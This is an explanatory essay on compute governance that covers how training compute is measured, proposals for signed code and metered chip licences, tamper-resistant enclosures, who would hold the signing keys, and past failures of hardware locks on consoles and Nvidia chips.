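# Signed code, chip licences and computing caps, and the objection that clusters evade them

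## What is being restricted: speed, total computation and clusters

Compute governance is the attempt to control how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power. To train the largest AI models, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its output. Some people who think such models could become dangerous want to build limits into the machines. Under their proposals, a fast computer would run only software that a safety authority had approved, or would stop working when its licence ran out, while slower computers would be unrestricted. Critics answer that someone could network many slow computers to match the power of a fast one. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the rule limits the speed of a machine, the total computation in a job, or the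 number of machines that work on the job together.

### Speed and total computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on a number with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of the hardware. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour.

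Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the formula that connects them:

total computation = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used

*Neurograf v1* (2026), for example, describes the training of five Romanian language models on four Nvidia H100 AI chips. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so four together peak at 3.96 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The training took 59.2 days, or 5.1 million seconds. At full speed, the four chips would have performed about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The developers put the actual total at 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 45 per cent of the peak.

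That is a good result, because chips spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and few jobs divide evenly among all the circuits. Epoch AI suggested some years ago that estimators assume 30 per cent for language models, and that figure does not look too low for newer hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent on Nvidia's more recent B300 chips, or 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21 per cent on the older A100. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it ran them, can therefore work out the maximum computation they could have done but not the actual amount.

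A chip's peak speed is higher for less precise numbers. Nvidia lists the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion for a 16-bit format common in AI training, and 3,958 trillion for an 8-bit one. The two larger figures also assume a shortcut that skips certain zeros and doubles the rating; without it, the 16-bit speed is the 990 trillion used above. A legal limit in FLOP/s therefore means little unless it specifies the number format and whether the shortcut counts.

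A training run can use fewer chips if it runs for longer. The Swiss language model in *Apertus* (2025) took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its developers estimate that this could be done in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. The four H100s in the Romanian project, working at the same rate as before, would need about 120 years. That is too long to be practical, so large training runs need many chips at once.

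### Chips, servers and clusters

A chip is a single processor. A server is a box that holds several chips, such as Nvidia's own H100 server, which has eight. A cluster is a set of chips or machines networked to work on one job, and the interconnect is the links that carry data between them.

The interconnect matters because chips that train one model must keep exchanging their results. Inside a server, Nvidia's dedicated link, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100, compared with 128 for the standard connection to the rest of the computer. Data travels between servers over a separate, usually slower network. Engineers put a cluster's machines close together, mostly in one building, so that the chips spend less time waiting for data.

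*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any computing power "that can be viewed as a single system", even when its parts are far apart. It also describes a narrower official definition, from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order told companies to report clusters that had a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at the plain 16-bit rate), had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and were in a single data centre. A hundred gigabits per second is 12.5 gigabytes per second, about a seventieth of the NVLink figure. If such a cluster were split between two cities and the halves trained one model together, it would still be a cluster in the broad sense but would have fallen outside the order's definition.

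### Signatures, start-up checks and attestation

A rule about software needs some way for a machine to recognise approved software. The standard tool is the digital signature, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out for the US government; NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The signer holds two related keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays secret and the public key can go to anyone. To approve a program and have a machine check the approval:

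1. The authority runs the program file through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any length to a short string. The string serves as the file's fingerprint, since even a tiny change to the file gives a different one.
2. The authority combines the fingerprint with its private key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the file.
3. The machine computes the fingerprint again from the file it has received, then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

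The test fails if anyone has altered the file or signed it with a different key. A pass proves only that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It is evidence that the program is safe only to the extent that the signer's judgement is reliable. The scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, as NIST stresses, because a thief could use it to approve any program.

Computers already make such checks when they start, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The main circuit board stores certificates, which are public keys with their owners' names. The first software to run uses them to check the small program that loads the operating system. If that program has no signature, or its certificate has been withdrawn, the start-up halts. If it passes, it loads the core of the operating system. The core must also pass a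 check, and it then checks the drivers, the programs that control individual devices.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the chain has to begin with something that nobody can rewrite. In Nvidia's recent AI chips, it begins with a key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. These chips load only firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) with Nvidia's signature, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The check covers only firmware, so the chip's owner can still run any other program, including training code that no authority has seen. Proposals for signed code would extend the check to those programs.

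A start-up check has another weakness for a regulator, because it happens inside the machine and nobody elsewhere can know that it took place. Attestation fills this gap. Each H100 has its own private key and, on request, produces a signed report with fingerprints of its firmware and important settings. The requester compares these with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine versions. Nvidia sells this as a way to confirm that a chip is authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended". Its customers mostly want to protect their data on rented machines, but an inspector could use the same report without visiting the building.

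The report covers only what the designers chose to measure. Nertney and Mandakolathur also place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threats the protection is meant to stop. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company and its customers, but less so when the person under restriction owns the chip and can take it to a workshop.

### Why people look to hardware

Developers build an AI model from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are information, so once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA. A trained model is also a file, so it is just as easy to copy.

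Chips are different, and Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through them, based on four properties. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide; their example is a 20,000-chip cluster, which draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. A chip's speed can be measured. Very few companies can make the chips. Others had made parts of this case earlier, including researchers at OpenAI, quoted in Asterisk magazine, who wrote in 2020 that the materials in chips are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

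The point about manufacturers still holds. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step of the supply chain as of July 2026 with the index that competition authorities use, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
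|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | one firm, about 86% | not available |
| Cloud computing | three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

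The share for AI chips is an analysts' estimate and the others change from quarter to quarter, but the differences between them are large enough that some error would not alter the pattern. A government that wanted a new lock in every AI chip would have to persuade a handful of manufacturers, whereas a rule for model developers would have to reach a much larger group whose membership changes more often. Even Nvidia, the leading chip designer, relies on other companies to make its chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises Nvidia's 2026 annual report as naming just two, TSMC and Samsung. But no single government controls the whole supply chain, because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and Samsung is South Korean.

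The best public estimate of AI chip sales is probably Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026. It put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the speed of all kinds of AI chip as a number of H100s. Chips can be counted, but the researchers had no register to consult, so they worked from earnings reports, company statements and press coverage. Epoch AI attributes 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The remaining 29 per cent is roughly four million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns a good part of it.

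Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms reduce the hardware a given model needs, that some dangerous models may be small, and that large clusters would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many sites. They still advised governments to leave small-scale computing and non-AI computing alone, mainly to protect privacy. Most proposals for hardware limits follow that advice in some form, which is why a determined person can find unrestricted machines to collect.

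### Four kinds of restriction

A rule can restrict what code may run, by requiring powerful machines to refuse any program without an approved signature. It can restrict how long or how much a chip may run, with a licence that expires on a certain date or after a certain number of FLOP. It can cap the FLOP/s of a single chip or computer, regardless of what it is connected to, and the clustering objection is aimed at this kind of limit. A rule can also restrict how much computing people may combine, by limiting the size of a cluster, the speed of the links inside it, or the total computation that goes into one model.

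## Allowing only approved code to run on powerful computers

A signed-code scheme would put a safety authority's public key into every computer above a certain speed or price. Such a computer would run a program only if the file carried a signature that fitted the key. Computers below the line would run anything their owners liked. A developer with a new program for a fast computer would go through these steps:

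1. The developer sends the authority the finished program and an account of its purpose.
2. The authority's reviewers examine the program and, if they are satisfied, sign it.
3. The developer copies the program and its signature to the fast computer.
4. The computer tests the signature against the authority's public key. If the signature is missing or does not fit, the program does not start.
5. If the developer later changes the program, even to correct a spelling mistake, the new version has to go back to the authority.

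The fourth step works only if the owner cannot replace the authority's key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which describes a similar check for chip licences, proposes that chips store the key in memory that nobody can modify.

The server's main processor needs a lock as well as the AI chip. The training program runs on this ordinary processor, which sends the AI chip a stream of small routines, called kernels, for operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Many kernels are the same whether the model predicts the shapes of proteins or writes essays, so a lock that checked only kernels would allow almost any program to run.

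These controls are not ready to install. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the question of how to make code run only with a licence that the chip verifies as unsolved. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) gave the most detailed design for hardware that could enforce such controls. They would attach a separate security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check the chip's work against a set of rules. They estimate that if manufacturers built this into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. A firmware update would be quicker but would rely on the weaker security of existing chips. The LessWrong post *can hardware save us from software* reports that nobody is actively working on the full design.

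### The $1,000 proposal and porby's signed drivers

The scheme came up in 2026 on LessWrong, an internet forum used by many people who worry about advanced AI. Adam Scholl had written that someone could probably, in principle, train a superintelligent AI on a laptop, and that permanently preventing this would take controls much more intrusive than those on nuclear material. Another contributor, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disagreed and suggested a rule that "AI chips that cost $1k+ can only run signed code". The contributor argued that this would hardly change anyone's life, because iPhones and Android phones already run only signed code, as do the consoles used for most gaming.

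Nick Tarleton replied that no law requires the locks on phones and consoles, and that anyone who dislikes them can easily buy an open machine. Tarleton also thought the rule would affect far more people than nuclear controls, which apply to reactor operators and people who handle uranium. But Tarleton conceded that if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply, not much would change in practice, and one could reasonably call the rule no more invasive than nuclear controls.

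The comparison with phones has another weakness. Apple reviews the apps in its store, but Android has long accepted apps that developers sign with their own keys. Such a signature shows that an update comes from the same people as the original app, even if nobody has reviewed either one. So phones are good evidence that billions of devices can check signatures without trouble, but they provide little evidence about an authority that would read each program and reject some on safety grounds.

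A threshold of $1,000 is also low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. The most expensive gaming graphics cards also cost more than $1,000.

*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, an earlier proposal posted on LessWrong by a user called porby in 2023, would make data-centre chips work only with signed drivers. All other software reaches the chip through the driver, so signing one driver for each type of chip would be enough, and nobody would have to review the millions of programs that use the chip. The chip would also stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission, which makes the proposal partly an operating licence. The regulator would withhold permission from owners who refused an inspection or could not show how they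 had obtained the chip.

porby did not try to approve training code at all. Human inspectors would find out how owners were using their chips, with some visits at random and full access to the machines. Small owners could mostly expect to be left alone, since a company with 16 H100s is far less of a risk than one with 140,000. Nvidia might even welcome the rules, porby thought, because they would make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market. One commenter objected that some computers hold secret or sensitive data and must stay off the internet, so they could not ask for permission. porby answered that the driver needs only a small signed token, which someone can carry in by hand.

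In the same discussion, another commenter wanted to limit the specifications of home graphics cards. porby doubted that such a limit would work, because a manufacturer could rearrange a chip to fall just under the limit and still perform as well as before. Manufacturers could get around a price threshold in the same way.

### A signature approves a file, not its use

Suppose the authority signs PyTorch, a free and widely used library for building and training AI models. It could hardly refuse, since hospitals and universities depend on the library as much as AI companies do. A company then installs the signed copy on 10,000 chips and gives it a dataset and a settings file that specifies the size of the model, neither of which the signature covers. The library's fingerprint is the same whether the company is training a model to find tumours in scans or one that the law forbids, so the computers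 will start either job.

It would help only a little if the authority insisted on signing the company's own training script as well. Researchers write most such scripts in Python, and a separate program, the interpreter, reads each script as data and carries out its instructions. If the authority signs an ordinary interpreter, it approves every Python script, including those not yet written. It could demand an interpreter that checks signatures on scripts, but the dataset would still be unchecked.

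Phones have the same gap, because a signed web browser will run whatever code a website sends it. This is tolerable because the browser isolates that code from the rest of the phone. Isolation does not help a regulator of AI training, who needs to prevent the computation itself.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose replacing the authority's judgement with mathematical proof. Powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. A machine can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote it. They point out that a property such as "nobody can get into this computer without valid credentials" is quite easy to specify precisely. But nobody has an equally precise specification for "the model that comes out of this training run will not be dangerous", and a proof about a general training library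 would have to hold for every dataset anyone might use with it.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that a chip that enforced safety rules entirely on its own would need a program that could decide, from technical information alone, whether any given computation was dangerous. They doubt that this is fully feasible, partly because the harm often comes from what people do with the results.

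### Signing the whole job

The authority could instead sign a complete job: the code, the settings, the fingerprint of the dataset, the number of chips and a maximum number of FLOP. The computers would then start only that job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related tool, a certificate generated by the chips to show that a particular model came from particular code and data. An inspector could use it to check that the company had run the job it submitted.

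This closes most of the gap, but the reviews would be slow. Petrie and Aarne, writing about audits of detailed computer logs, expect that skilled engineers might need a lot of time to make sure a developer had not disguised a forbidden job, especially when developers use very different designs. Engineers also change settings during a long run, and each change would need a new signature unless the first approval had allowed for it. Reinforcement learning is even harder to review because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the data does not exist when the authority signs. The authority could approve only the program that sets the tasks and scores the attempts.

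The developer would also have to show the authority the code and data that AI companies guard most closely. Petrie and Aarne describe a less revealing arrangement, in which the hardware takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores only their fingerprints. If an auditor asks, the developer produces the full snapshots and the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. The developer could also keep the logs and hand them over only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Or the regulator could receive them after a delay, when the methods in them are no longer new. But these arrangements all check jobs that have already run, whereas the attraction of signed code is that the computer blocks a forbidden job before it starts.

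The burden on ordinary users depends on the size below which a job needs no approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes requiring approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, allowing smaller runs without either, and banning larger ones. The Romanian language models took 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, just below the approval threshold, while the Swiss model Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ and would have been banned.

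### Signing only narrow applications

Another answer is to sign only programs with a single use, such as a weather model or a chatbot that has already passed its safety tests, and not general tools. The AI researcher David Krueger mentioned a "white list" of permitted types of AI system in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians (recorded on openparliament.ca). He preferred to stop making the chips altogether, which he considered more robust than any complicated system of technical checks.

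Aarne and Petrie can imagine governments adopting such a list after a serious accident. The rules would ban every job above a moderate number of FLOP and then allow exceptions one type at a time, starting in data centres that only run finished models. They also describe a way to build the restriction into the software. Developers would reach the chip only through a fixed set of commands, chosen so that some forbidden jobs are impossible to write. The commands might, for example, require the developer to enter the model's size, which the hardware could then check automatically.

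Reviewing programs would take less time than reviewing whole jobs, because one approval covers everyone who runs the same program. It would also be less intrusive, since the authority would examine the program and not each customer's data. But it would hinder ordinary use much more. An engineer who wrote a new car-crash simulation, or a student who wrote a different kind of model, could not run it on their own fast chip until a reviewer had read the code. The contributor who proposed the $1,000 rule expected it to make no huge economic difference outside AI. That is plausible for people who buy finished software, but many users of fast chips write their own.

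### Having the chip inspect the job

The hardware could also check the job while it runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power that a single Nvidia H200 chip drew during different kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that had not been used to develop it. Training stood out mainly when the program updated the numbers inside the model.

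Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four different ways and made 680 recordings of the results. They prepared the detector for evasion, but each time without showing it the disguise they were about to test. It caught training at least 99 per cent of the time against three of the disguises and did less well against the fourth. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip, and they say it is not a comprehensive test against an adversary.

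*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts something similar with readings the chips already produce, which reveal nothing about a model's contents or its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is closer to what a signed-code scheme needs, because it starts from the work the operator has declared. It compares a detector built without any examples of training workloads with the usual kind, which learns from labelled examples.

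Automatic inspection takes almost no reviewers' time and exposes few secrets, and most users would notice nothing until a false alarm. With a million chips, though, a 3 per cent error rate would produce 30,000 wrong results in every round of readings. A developer might then have to reveal a confidential job to prove it was allowed. Petrie and Aarne suggest the developer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless job.

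A more serious limitation is that these detectors recognise training in general, while the law would forbid only some of it. To measure the size of a training run, Petrie and Aarne would have developers declare each operation, and the security processor would recompute random samples to check that the chip had performed it. They estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per second, which amounts to one gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000 chips and ten for a cluster of a million. Ten gigabytes per second is more than a solid-state drive can write, so the chips would have to summarise the records as they produced them. In some modern models, the input data also determines which parts of the model are used. Their developers could not declare the whole computation in advance, so the processor would have to check it step by step.

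The most workable combination for large training runs is probably to require approval for jobs above a certain size and to check automatically that the chips are running the approved job. A regulator who did both would gain little from also signing the training library.

### Who would hold the signing key

Whoever held the private key would decide which code the fastest computers could run. A government with sole control could favour its own companies, or refuse to sign a model because it disliked the model's political answers. In a fast-moving industry, delaying approval by a few months could do nearly as much damage as refusing it.

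A commenter on porby's post wrote that if chips need regularly renewed permission to run, whoever grants it has a kill switch for any vital service that runs on them. The commenter compared the idea with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read the messages it protected, and few people wanted it. porby replied that consumers would never have to deal with the AI rules, and that other countries could have their own agencies. Sastry and colleagues favour governing AI through hardware, but they wrote that remote enforcement has significant downsides and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

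Several governments could share control by signing jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which the chips for a leading-edge training run would start only when all the parties had approved the job. No government could then secretly approve a forbidden run of its own. But each would have to learn enough about the job to judge it, so companies would be showing their plans to rival states that could also veto them.

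Aarne and Petrie propose that governments sign the rules instead of the jobs, so that the jobs stay private. The manufacturer would put the public keys of several major states into each security processor, and the processor would accept new rules only if all of those states had signed them. Any state could then block a rule that favoured another. But the state most willing to take risks could also block any rule it found too strict.

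Majority voting would avoid that, but it would leave some states unable to block rules that harm them. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state with four can block it alone, but the others could outvote a state with three and slow down the kind of chip or model that state mostly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

The rules would also have to expire, perhaps every three months, because otherwise owners could ignore new ones. But if the chips lock when the rules expire, any state with a veto can threaten to shut down everyone's machines. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules. But if an extension needed only one or two signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

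In the worst case Aarne and Petrie describe, one state finds a way to break the locks and could then use its veto to block the repair, while all the others remain bound by the rules. They think even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. On balance, they expect an agreement to be more stable if the chips only report what they have done and governments respond to violations, because the other side can then abandon the limits as soon as it detects cheating.

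To protect users from censorship, Aarne and Petrie suggest guaranteeing some computing that no later rule could ban. Small clusters with slow connections could run anything, and jobs that the authorities had approved could stay approved for ever. They consider this very hard to build into early versions. David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, wanted to go further and have the chips reject any future rules that would undermine privacy or security. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of that vision are probably infeasible at first, for technical and political reasons. Until someone solves those problems, the chip itself would not protect users from an abusive rule that all the key-holders had signed.

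## Operating licences for chips, and whether owners can break the locks

An operating licence is permission to use a chip, whatever program the owner runs on it. The authority that issues the licence needs to know who has the chip, and may ask what it is for, but does not have to read any code. This avoids the slow reviews of a signed-code scheme. But the authority has less control between renewals, because a licensed chip can still train a forbidden model, and the authority's main power is to refuse the next licence.

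Some companies already sell licences of this kind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock extra functions in Intel's processors.

### How offline licensing works

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed licences for AI chips in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the three parts of their system as a licence, a meter that tracks the chip's use, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the check in a "security module", a protected component that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and licence were both up to date. The scheme is called offline licensing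 because the licence, like porby's signed token, can reach a chip with no internet connection.

The simplest version is the one that Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed as a firmware update for existing chips. It works like this:

1. The owner reads the chip's ID number and sends it to the regulator, along with any details the regulator wants about the owner, the location and the purpose.
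2. The regulator writes a file that contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance, and signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip tests the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the ID matches its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
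4. If everything fits, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter runs down while the chip is on. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The ID prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the licence number prevents them from loading the same licence twice. An owner could still save up unused licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that the regulator send new ones only after the chips have attested that they used the old ones. A small drawback for honest owners is that a chip loses whatever remains of its allowance when it is switched off.

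Petrie thought in 2024 that existing chips could have such a system within a year. The H100 already checks its firmware, and Nvidia's description implies that it also has the other main features required, which are rejecting older versions and having some memory that outsiders cannot easily rewrite. But the regulator would need the manufacturer to sign the new firmware.

### Licences for time and licences for computation

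A licence can expire on a date or after a set amount of use. A date is easier to write into a law, but the chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. A date also gives a hospital chip that is busy for an hour a day the same permission as one that trains a model day and night. With a metered licence, the regulator can give the hospital a smaller allowance.

Petrie's clock cycles are somewhere between the two, because they measure how long the chip has been running, not how much computation it has done, but they still limit that computation. A chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second would use up 10¹⁵ cycles in a little over six days. At the H100's peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, it could perform at most about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. Training the Swiss model Apertus, which took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would use more than 12,000 such licences even if the chips never waited for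 data. The real number would be several times higher.

The regulator can therefore calculate a limit for any group of chips:

total computation ≤ number of licences × cycles per licence × maximum FLOP per cycle

This formula does not depend on how the chips are connected. Every operation happens on some chip and within that chip's allowance, so a thousand licences permit at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP whether the chips are in one building or a thousand. Owners who use slow links get less computation from each licence, because cycles are used up even while the chips wait. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends metering because, once each chip has a finite budget, any training run above a certain size needs renewed permission.

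The limit holds only if every relevant chip needs a licence. Older chips without the lock, smuggled chips that someone has unlocked, and home graphics cards that the law doesn't cover would all add computing that the regulator had not counted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined what happens as dangerous models require less computing. They argue that controls on individual chips keep working as long as the rules cover only AI chips, because each chip is watched separately, but that hidden chips become much harder to find. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no publicly known owner.

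The formula also limits the combined computing of all licence holders, rather than the amount that goes into one model. Fifty companies could each obtain a modest allowance for an innocent purpose and then pool their chips. To prevent this, the regulator would have to find out who was working with whom, or issue so few licences that even the combined computing was safe, which would leave little for anyone else.

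Counting clock cycles has another drawback, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The regulator would have to assume the faster rate or count something else. Kulp and colleagues listed several alternatives, including the number of times the arithmetic circuits are used, the data sent to memory or between chips, and the energy consumed. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that many of them are training one model. Using several meters would also make tampering harder, because the chip could compare their readings.

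The size of the allowance determines how quickly the regulator can stop chips. With the allowance in Petrie's example, most chips would stop within about a week of the last licence being issued, if nobody had saved any licences. An allowance ten times larger would mean less paperwork, but owners who had just renewed could keep running their chips for two months after the regulator decided to stop them.

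### The FlexHEG design

A chip with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could enforce many rules, including the operating licence. The FlexHEG's security processor might measure a training run, and governments might sign the rules, as the previous section described. The general design comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024).

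The security processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so all data and instructions pass through it. It can block them, encrypt them, or sign a statement about them. Suppose nobody may use more than a certain number of FLOP on one model without a licence. Each processor keeps a record of the computation behind every intermediate result and sends it with the result to the next chip. The processors add up the records and block any step that would exceed the limit without a licence. The same equipment could also limit which chips may connect.

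The AI chip, its memory and the security processor are inside a sealed enclosure with sensors in its walls. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged. If they detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses throughout it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* requires this response to be fully separate from the security processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

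New rules arrive as signed firmware updates. Governments could sign them, but the chip's owner could also set the rules alone, perhaps to prove something to a customer.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the owner fears being caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before the intruder can use it, is much harder to build but necessary if the owner might break the rules openly.

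Heat is one difficulty with such enclosures. Manufacturers have protected small encryption processors with them for more than twenty years, and IBM sells one that meets the highest level of the relevant US standard. But an H100 gives off about 700 watts from an area a little larger than a postage stamp. Petrie and colleagues estimate that if this heat had to pass through two centimetres of solid copper, the chip would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. That might be tolerable for an H100, but later chips produce more heat. Liquid cooling inside the enclosure would help.

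Maintenance is another problem, because AI chips often fail and technicians need to reach them. A larger enclosure around a group of chips would be quicker to design, but technicians would have to open it more often, and an attacker who defeated it would get access to all the chips inside.

### How close the hardware is

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were building a prototype from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which went on the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne aimed to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the enormous data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They also wanted it to add no more than about 1 or 2 per cent to costs in typical cases, or 5 per cent if the law required it.

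One proposal to save time is to fit the security processor to existing designs. It could replace the network card an AI chip uses to communicate with other servers, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer might be able to build it. But an owner can separate an added part from the chip more easily than one built into it.

There has been some progress since then, but mostly in plans and proposals. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research programme, which suggests that private work has not been enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026), from researchers at Oxford, still listed tamper-proof enclosures and monitoring inside chips among "proposed solutions". In July 2026, Koopmanschap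 and Barten reviewed eight detailed plans for international AI agreements. Three included offline licensing through firmware and four included kill switches, while seven included on-site inspectors. The 2027 target now looks very optimistic for the complete design, although a simple firmware licence could come sooner if a manufacturer agreed to it.

### Locks against the person who owns the machine

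Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. But a chip licence has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has the machine and can spend months studying it.

Games consoles provide the longest record of locks that owners might try to break. Their makers want them to run only approved games, but millions of curious owners have them at home. People have also tried to break Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining and the protected computing features of recent data-centre hardware.

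| Hardware | What the lock protected | Time until a serious public failure | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Xbox (2001) | Approved software only | About six months | The owner could obtain a secret key from the machine |
| Sony PlayStation 3 (2006) | Approved software only | About four years | Mistakes in Sony's signatures exposed private keys |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | Approved software only | About one year | Permanent start-up code in its Nvidia processor had a flaw |
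| Nvidia RTX 3060 (2021) | Limit on mining speed | Less than three weeks | Nvidia released a driver without the limit |
| Nvidia H100 protected computing (2023) | Secret data and honest attestation | About two years | Researchers obtained attestation keys from the server's processor |

These failures had different causes, and some would have been easier to avoid than others. Nintendo could not repair the start-up code in consoles it had already sold, because the code was permanent. A regulator would want its lock to be permanent too, so any flaw in the lock would be just as hard to fix. The PlayStation 3's lock may have lasted longer because Sony at first let owners install the Linux operating system. The hackers who broke it argued that this had removed much of the reason to attack it. A regulator could reduce the incentive to break its locks in the same way, by leaving ordinary users plenty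 of freedom.

Microsoft did much better with the Xbox One. For more than ten years after its release in 2013, nobody publicly broke the protection that checks its software at start-up. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, explained in a 2019 talk that the designers treated the console's owner as the attacker from the beginning. They wanted an attack to cost more than a player could save by copying games. This is the best evidence that a lock can hold against the device's owner. But a console is worth a few hundred dollars and a cluster of AI chips hundreds of millions, so an attacker would have far more to gain.

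Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a limit on what a graphics chip can do. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up Nvidia's gaming cards, so the company made the RTX 3060 mine at half speed. It described the limit as a secure link between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Within three weeks, Nvidia itself had released a test driver without the limit. It introduced a stronger limit that May, but mining programs soon recovered much of the lost speed and had recovered all of it a year later.

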